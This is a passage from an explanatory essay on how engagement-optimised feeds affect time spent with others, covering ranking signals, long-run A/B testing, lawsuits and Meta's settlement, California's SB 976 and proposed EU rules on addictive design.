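| Minutes a day on games and leisure computing | 25 | 37 |

People who met in person in 2025 spent slightly longer together than those who met in 2015. The average time together across everyone fell because fewer people met on any given day. This fits the idea that phones discourage people from going out more than they shorten the time people spend together once they meet, but tiredness, prices or working from home could produce the same pattern.

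The survey counts only a person's main activity. It may record dinner with friends as eating and a film with the family as television, so it misses a good deal of the time people spend together. The 2025 figures also include no diaries from October or early November, because a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

Voronoi's *Young Americans spend much more time alone* reports that the time Americans aged 15 to 29 spend physically alone rose by about 45% between 2010 and 2023, from around four hours a day to six. The increase was slow in the late 2010s and sharp during the pandemic, and it has not reversed. If feeds were the only cause, the rise should have been steadier. The pandemic probably broke the habit of meeting in person, and better entertainment at home may have made it harder to restart.

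Time alone is a poor measure of loneliness. Our World in Data notes that older Americans spend more time alone but are not necessarily lonelier. The survey behind its figures also counts video calls with family as time alone.

### Do online hours replace meetings or support them?

Time online can increase or reduce the time people spend together in person, depending on how they use it. Ten minutes of messaging may lead to an evening in a pub with friends, while an hour of watching strangers' videos doesn't lead to any meeting. Comparing people who spend different amounts of time online doesn't show which effect it has, because sociable people may both message and meet their friends more than others do.

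Kimbrough's results show that young men's gaming time came largely out of television, which weakens the case that the twelve extra minutes a day of games and computing replaced the six lost minutes of socialising. Experiments provide better evidence, but their results conflict. People who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reported spending more time with family and friends, which suggests that the site had been replacing some of that time. In the first months of Australia's social media ban for under-16s, children's time with friends did not measurably change, but most of them had kept using the platforms, so the ban had freed little time.

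Whether time online replaces time with friends in person probably depends on what the service is for. Group chats and event invitations help people to meet, and a child who loses them may see less of her friends. A video feed doesn't help people to meet, and a company that optimises it for time spent gains nothing when a viewer puts the phone down to go out. As people use social platforms less for keeping in touch and more for filling spare time, their hours online are more likely to replace seeing friends in person.

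Recommended videos may replace meetings with friends, while messages may support them. An experiment could test this by removing only the recommended videos from some people's apps and only the messages from others', then tracking how often they met friends in the following months. If both effects are real, people without the videos should meet friends more often, and people without messages less often.

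### Can social life in a virtual world be real?

All these figures are based on the assumption that only physical company counts. If the driver spends Saturday night at home in VRChat with friends from three countries, a time diary records him as alone. Whether he has lost anything is partly a philosophical question.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the machine. He thought people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured for them.

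David Chalmers replies in *Reality+* (2022) that a virtual world need not be like Nozick's machine, which runs a programme fixed in advance for a person who believes that everything in it is real. People in a virtual world usually know where they are, make their own choices and deal with other people who are making theirs. They can form real friendships. Chalmers also points out that cities are artificial, yet people don't generally think that life in a city is an illusion.

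Nozick expected people to refuse to enter the experience machine, and they may also do so partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

Chalmers has the better case where virtual worlds bring people together. A disabled person who can't easily leave home, or a teenager with no one nearby who shares her interests, may have a fuller social life in a headset than outside it. His argument is weaker for a virtual world that a company fills with artificial characters and adjusts to keep one customer there. The driver still makes choices in such a world, but if nobody else is there, he may be as wrong to believe he has made friends as he would be in Nozick's tank.

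Some roles also require physical presence. A virtual friend who listens to the driver's troubles still can't drive him to hospital. The driver can't put his daughter to bed while he is in a headset, so he could be failing as a father even if he has real friends online.

Virtual communities also depend on whoever owns the servers, as Horizon Worlds users found when Meta moved to take the platform off headsets. People who meet nowhere else rely on one company to keep their meeting place open, much as the people of Marienthal relied on its factory.

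## Attempts to change what the systems optimise

TikTok's log records that the bus driver watched for two hours, but not that he had meant to watch for thirty minutes. For its recommender to account for the difference, a company would have to collect other information, such as his answer to a question, and give it weight in the ranking. Engineers have experimented with this for years. Courts and governments are now pressing for change too, but mostly by restricting features, hours of use and users' ages, which does not change what the recommender optimises.

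### Adding a survey answer to the score

YouTube has long used survey answers to bring its recommendations closer to what satisfies viewers, as *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) notes. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Since few people answer, a model is trained to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

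The prediction can then join the weighted sum that ranks the feed. Suppose a platform scores each video as

V = 2m + ws

where m is the expected number of minutes watched, s is the predicted chance that the viewer would call the video worth their time, and w is the weight on that answer. The platform is choosing between a lesson on mending a tap and a compilation of lorry crashes.

| | Minutes (m) | Worth my time (s) | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 5 |
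|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap lesson | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Lorry crashes | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The lesson ranks first when w is above 4. The platform then gives up one expected minute of viewing in that slot to show a video that the viewer is much more likely to be glad they watched.

The signal is weaker when few viewers answer. If 20 people have rated a video and 12 of them liked it, the true share could easily be 21 percentage points higher or lower. With 2,000 ratings the margin shrinks to about 2 points, but few videos get that many. The model therefore has to generalise from other videos and other viewers, and when it has little evidence its predictions stay close to the average. If it predicted 0.6 for the lesson and 0.5 for the crashes, the scores at the same weight would be 6.0 and 7.5, and the crashes would rank first again. The platform would have to raise w above 20 to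 put the lesson first, which would also magnify every error in the predictions.

The model also has to predict survey answers largely from behaviour. If the best evidence that someone valued a video is that they watched it to the end, the survey prediction adds little to the watch-time prediction. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. For example, someone scrolling at midnight against their own intentions probably won't fill one in.

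Video-makers can game the signal once they know it affects ranking. The maker of the crash compilation could add a sentimental ending or ask viewers for five stars. If that raised the prediction from 0.3 to 0.75, the video would score 8.75 and rank above the lesson without being any more useful. Viewers can distort the signal too, by giving high marks to documentaries they feel they ought to like.

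A company can also defeat the purpose of surveying users by setting w, the weight on their answers, to whatever value keeps people watching longest. The answers then affect recommendations only to the extent that they increase viewing time.

Surveys about individual videos also can't detect whether someone watched for too long. The driver might honestly give five stars to each of 150 clips and still wish he had stopped after 40. The platform could ask him the next morning whether he had watched for longer than he meant to, but it would have only one answer for all 150 recommendations, and it would be hard to tell which of them had kept him watching.

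### Quality, diversity and users' own goals

Some signals need no survey of the viewer. A platform can judge the item itself, for example by the reputation of its publisher or by software that looks for insults. It can also look at who likes the item. Suppose half of all readers like each of two posts. The first pleases 90% of one political camp and 10% of the other, while the second pleases 50% of both. One way to reward agreement across the divide is to multiply the two shares and take the square root:

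√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The second post now ranks higher, although the posts are equally popular overall. Researchers call this bridging.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham and colleagues (2024), summarises what companies had learned about such signals. It grew out of a day-long workshop for people from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement retains users, and that platforms can retain more of them by adding measures of quality and survey answers about individual items. Changes to ranking seldom shifted wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Much of the evidence came from the companies, which choose what to publish.

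The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since tested several such signals on three platforms without the companies' help. Stray and colleagues scored posts with language models, which solve the problem of sparse answers because they can rate every post. Their five feeds together reduced hostility between American political parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it had been widening every two and a half years.

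Software ratings have their own weakness, because they depend on how a model classifies posts as constructive or fair. Whoever writes the model's instructions sets the criteria, and people who write posts can learn which phrases score well.

The effect on engagement depended on the platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Unlike the others, the feed that replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties made no clear difference to time on Facebook or Reddit and reduced time on X. A signal can therefore reduce viewing time for one company and increase it for another, so general claims about how much engagement a company loses by improving its feed are unreliable.

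Users could also set the goal themselves. The driver might tell the app that he wants woodwork, no crashes and half an hour at most. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool, built by Kolluri and colleagues, that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, as they read. Letting users choose avoids the question of who decides what is good for whom. But Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use platforms' controls, though the choices of those who do fit well with other measures of quality. More people may use Meta's pages where users describe what they want to see, since typing a sentence is easier than adjusting settings.

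Letting users list preferred topics may also fail to stop them from spending more time on a feed than they want to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user gets more value from each video when the feed is better, but the user's impulsive side may be just as likely to want another. To help someone stop after half an hour, the system would need a goal that includes that time limit.

### Tests that run for long enough

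A company's decision to adopt any of these signals depends on how long it tests them. Stray and colleagues report that, in the industry's experience, users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, and many A/B tests end well before that. A long holdout test keeps a random group of users on the old version for many months after everyone else has moved to the new one, so the company can see slow effects.

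Suppose a calmer feed cuts each user's viewing by 2% at once but lowers the share who leave the service each month from 3% to 2.7%. In month n, total viewing relative to the old feed is

0.98 × (0.973 / 0.970)ⁿ.

This passes 1 in the seventh month. A company that ran a four-week test would reject the calmer feed, even though a year-long test would show that it increased total viewing.

Facebook's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but that use recovered over the following year and ended slightly higher.

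| Change | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| Demoting posts that users would call "bad for the world" (Facebook, 2020) | People opened the app less often, until the company weakened the change |
| Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down (Stray and colleagues) | Apparently less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |
| Favouring posts that both parties would value (Stray and colleagues) | No clear change on Facebook or Reddit, less time on X |
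| Sending fewer notifications (Facebook, 2022) | A fall, then a full recovery |
| Letting users set goals | Little evidence, since few people use the controls |

In the first row, which comes from a 2020 report in The New York Times, Facebook kept a version that demoted the posts less strongly and did not reduce visits. This is what usually happens when a signal conflicts with the measure used to decide launches.

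Retention is still a poor substitute for wellbeing, because people also return to things out of habit. A holdout test could include a survey asking both groups how their lives were going, but it would need answers from roughly 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 standard deviations, about a third of the effect of leaving Facebook. If 2% of those invited replied, almost two million people would have to be invited for each group, which a platform with a billion users could do but outsiders can't.

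### Verdicts, penalties and Meta's settlement

Courts have so far acted mainly by awarding damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's parent company, responsible for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes testimony that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. Her lawyers attacked the design of the services, which matters because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The trial judge reportedly upheld the verdict in June.

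New Mexico's case against Meta reportedly led to a jury penalty of $375 million and then, in August, to an order for $567 million that did not change the company's algorithms.

The largest case ended in a settlement. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had taken Meta to trial in Oakland that August, seeking penalties that 张 puts at $1.4 trillion. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle the claims of 52 attorneys general, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time on its apps. It will also limit "likes" for teenagers, according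 to *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026).

Meta's revenue is about $63 billion a quarter, so it takes in $6 million roughly every 13 minutes and $17.1 billion in about 25 days. If a design feature raises time on Meta's apps by 1%, and revenue rises in proportion, the feature brings in about $2.5 billion a year. A single payment for past conduct doesn't reduce that future gain, so it changes the company's incentives only if Meta expects to pay again for keeping the feature. A $6 million verdict may influence designers more than its size suggests, because many other plaintiffs can bring similar cases.

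The time limits change Meta's incentives more directly, at least for teenagers who reach them. Once teenagers have used up their daily time, Meta can't get more of it that day by making the feed more absorbing. Below the limit, Meta still gains by holding their attention, and the reported terms don't require it to train its recommender for any other goal.

A user who reaches a time limit on one platform can also switch to a rival. Holt (2026), in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits for teenagers too. Meta benefits if its competitors accept the same restrictions, but the request also makes sense for users. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, capping time on every platform removes the incentive to make apps habit-forming, whereas capping it on one leaves the others free to compete for the time users no longer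 spend there.

### California's law and the free-speech objection

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, comes closer to regulating the ranking. Stanciuc (2026) sets out its main provisions in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. Platforms may not give minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent verifiably consents. By default, personalisation is off and the feed stops after an hour a day. From 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor.

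Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that arranging a feed is a form of speech. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court case, Moody v. NetChoice, which treated a platform's decisions about what content to allow as protected expression. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to bar posts about self-harm conveys a moral judgment. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because software predicts that they will watch, regardless of the company's own views.

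The distinction is useful but less clear than the mirror metaphor suggests. People at the company choose the weights in a ranking formula, and some of their choices express values, as when Facebook decided that conversations between friends mattered more than passive viewing. Unlike a mirror, a feed can also change what its users later want to watch, which gives the state a stronger reason to regulate.

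Under Judge Davila's reasoning, a feed that ranks purely by predicted viewing would have little protection as speech, while one that promotes constructive posts and demotes insults looks much more like editorial judgment. A government could therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require one of the alternatives researchers have tested. The ruling is provisional because Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, and a higher court may disagree.

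SB 976 defines the problem by the data a feed uses and doesn't mention what the feed is optimised to increase. As Stanciuc describes the law, a feed trained to show a teenager only what she would later call worth her time would seem to need parental consent if it learned her tastes from her viewing. A feed that is the same for everyone would seem not to need consent, even if it were full of lurid clips chosen to hold people's attention. An inspector can easily check whether a feed responds to past behaviour. A feed's objective is harder to inspect, and a company could comply on paper with a rule about objectives while still using A/B tests to select for time spent.

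### How European law defines addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its preamble mentions interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions", according to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, though the Act doesn't use the phrase "addictive design". In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken it. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess and limit the risks from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender.

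A preliminary finding sets out the European Commission's case, and the company can respond or offer changes before any final decision. According to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026), the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta in April over children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook. Another against Meta reportedly followed in July. That month the EU also called for a "youth mode" without addictive features, according to South China Morning Post's *EU demands 'youth mode' to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026).

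The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Galissaire explains that they suggest platforms adapt their recommenders so that minors see harmful content less often, and turn off by default any features that can contribute to excessive use. A platform could keep harmful videos out of a child's feed and still train its recommender to maximise the time the child spends on other videos. The guidelines describe ways to meet a broad duty to protect minors, but a platform can argue that it meets the duty by other means.

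Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go further. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Neither is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September. Galissaire explains that it would ban designs on social media and video-sharing platforms that are meant or likely to make minors use the platforms compulsively or too much. Its examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull children back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and streaks that penalise a missed day. Because a likely effect would be enough, regulators would not have to prove intent. The proposal would also extend safety duties to online games, AI companions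 and general chatbots.

The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November and covers consumers of all ages. It would extend consumer law, which traditionally concerns decisions to buy. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the text treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A feature that keeps someone watching could therefore count as a commercial practice that distorts a decision, even if they never pay for anything.

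Article 17 of the proposal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. 张 adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and says the AI provision targets systems that simulate a human relationship to prolong a conversation. Adults would have the right to switch these features off.

| | California's SB 976 | EU KIDS Act | EU Digital Fairness Act |
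|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | Court refused to block it in August | Proposed | Proposed |
| What it treats as addictive | Feeds personalised from past behaviour | Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Listed features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| Who must switch it off | The platform, unless a parent consents | The platform, unless it has established that the user is an adult | The adult user |

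Both European proposals would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*; Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $15 billion, close to the total of its American settlement, and the Commission could impose it again if the company didn't change.

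### Hours, ages and the cost of checking

The KIDS Act would also set limits by age. Children under 13 could not have their own social media accounts, though parents could give them access to some video services made for younger children. At 13 and 14 they could have a "mini account" set up by a parent, with limited contacts and an hour of screen time a day, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). From 15 they could open an account on their own, but the design rules would protect them until 18.

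If each service applies the one-hour daily limit separately, a 13-year-old with four apps could still spend four hours a day on them, which is as long as British children of 13 and 14 already spend online in total. A single limit across all services would prevent this, but someone would have to record everything she used, which would intrude on her privacy far more than the apps' own logs do.

Age limits also burden adults, because a platform can't identify children without checking everyone's age. Under the KIDS Act, the design rules apply until the provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult would therefore get a calmer version of TikTok until he proved his age, and TikTok would have a strong reason to ask him for proof. He might be better off refusing and keeping the calmer version.

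Age checks create records that can leak, and they make it harder to read or speak anonymously. They also get some people's ages wrong. If facial age estimation wrongly classed one adult in fifty as a minor, a service with 50 million adult users would misclassify a million of them, many of whom would then have to show a document. A digital token that confirms only that its holder is over 18 would reveal much less, as long as its issuer can't see where people use it.

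The French parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council halted it over free expression, privacy and the way it would verify ages, according to 张. The Digital Fairness Act avoids part of this problem. Its rules on advertising and pricing for minors apply when a trader is reasonably certain of someone's age, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that they don't require the trader to collect more personal data to find out. This weakens protection, since a company that avoids learning its users' ages may escape the rules.

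Age limits may also have little effect. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* calls the effectiveness of blanket bans doubtful, and in Australia most under-16s were still using restricted platforms months after the ban. A design rule has the advantage that it still protects a child who lies about her age, unless the platform believes her. Under the KIDS Act, an account with an unverified birthday would still have the calmer design.

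### The off switch

Adults would get much less help. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered requiring platforms to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but decided against it, partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that the law would leave people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test to hold their attention. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until users turned them on.

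Defaults matter a great deal when few people change their settings. About two in a thousand teenagers took up Instagram's tools for limiting use. Suppose that turning off autoplay would save a user 20 minutes a day. If the same share of users turned it off, the average saving across all users would be 2.4 seconds a day. If autoplay were off by default and half of users left it off, the average would be ten minutes. Adults would be equally free to choose in both cases.

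The Commission is right that many people like these features. Someone who plays videos while cooking would have to turn autoplay on, and if every app asked about six features, users would soon click through the questions without reading them. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a similar problem with off switches, and compares them to the cookie banners that companies made difficult to navigate. The proposal contains one defence against this, an article listed by Sibony and colleagues that prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. A company that hid the switch deep in its menus would therefore risk a fine.

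*Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (EDRi, 2026) proposes that features that reward users for spending time or money should stay off until the user explicitly chooses them, with one clearly visible way to turn them off again. That would limit the number of questions users are asked, but it wouldn't change the recommender. A user who switched off autoplay would still have a feed ranked to make the next video hard to refuse. Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but users have to choose that too.

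*Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), argues that addictive design may already breach EU privacy law, for instance if a company uses personal data unfairly or for purposes that people didn't agree to. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that an explicit right to an off switch could weaken such arguments, because a company accused of manipulation could point to the switch.

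### How much evidence a rule needs

TikTok made the more basic objection, in its submission to the Commission, that the science of digital addiction was still developing and that screen time alone was a poor measure of harm. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, an unofficial summary of the submission, the company preferred the term "persuasive design" and wanted platforms to assess and manage risks under existing law. TikTok has an interest in avoiding bans, but it is right about screen time and about how unsettled the research on teenagers' mental health is.

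The objection is much weaker against a consumer law for adults. Supporters of such a law need to show that autoplay leads many people to continue when they would have chosen in advance to stop, not that it makes them depressed. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which self-set limits cut phone use by 16%, is good evidence that people often continue in this way. But it didn't test autoplay or streaks separately, so the list in Article 17 rests more on a plausible account of how the features work than on measurements of each.

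The Commission's estimate of the benefits deserves similar caution. According to 张, its impact assessment predicts that the Digital Fairness Act would spare consumers €88.4 billion in losses between 2025 and 2035. With lost time included, the predicted benefit is €13.7 billion a year, about twenty times the predicted cost to businesses of €678 million a year. These benefits cover the whole law, including its rules on subscriptions and deceptive websites. The first figure averages €8.8 billion a year, which suggests that lost time accounts for roughly €5 billion a year. That part depends on how many people would use an off switch, which a trial could measure before the law took effect. A platform could show the switch to one random group of adults, turn the features off by default for another, change nothing for a third group, and ask all three a few months later whether they were spending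 their evenings as they had meant to.
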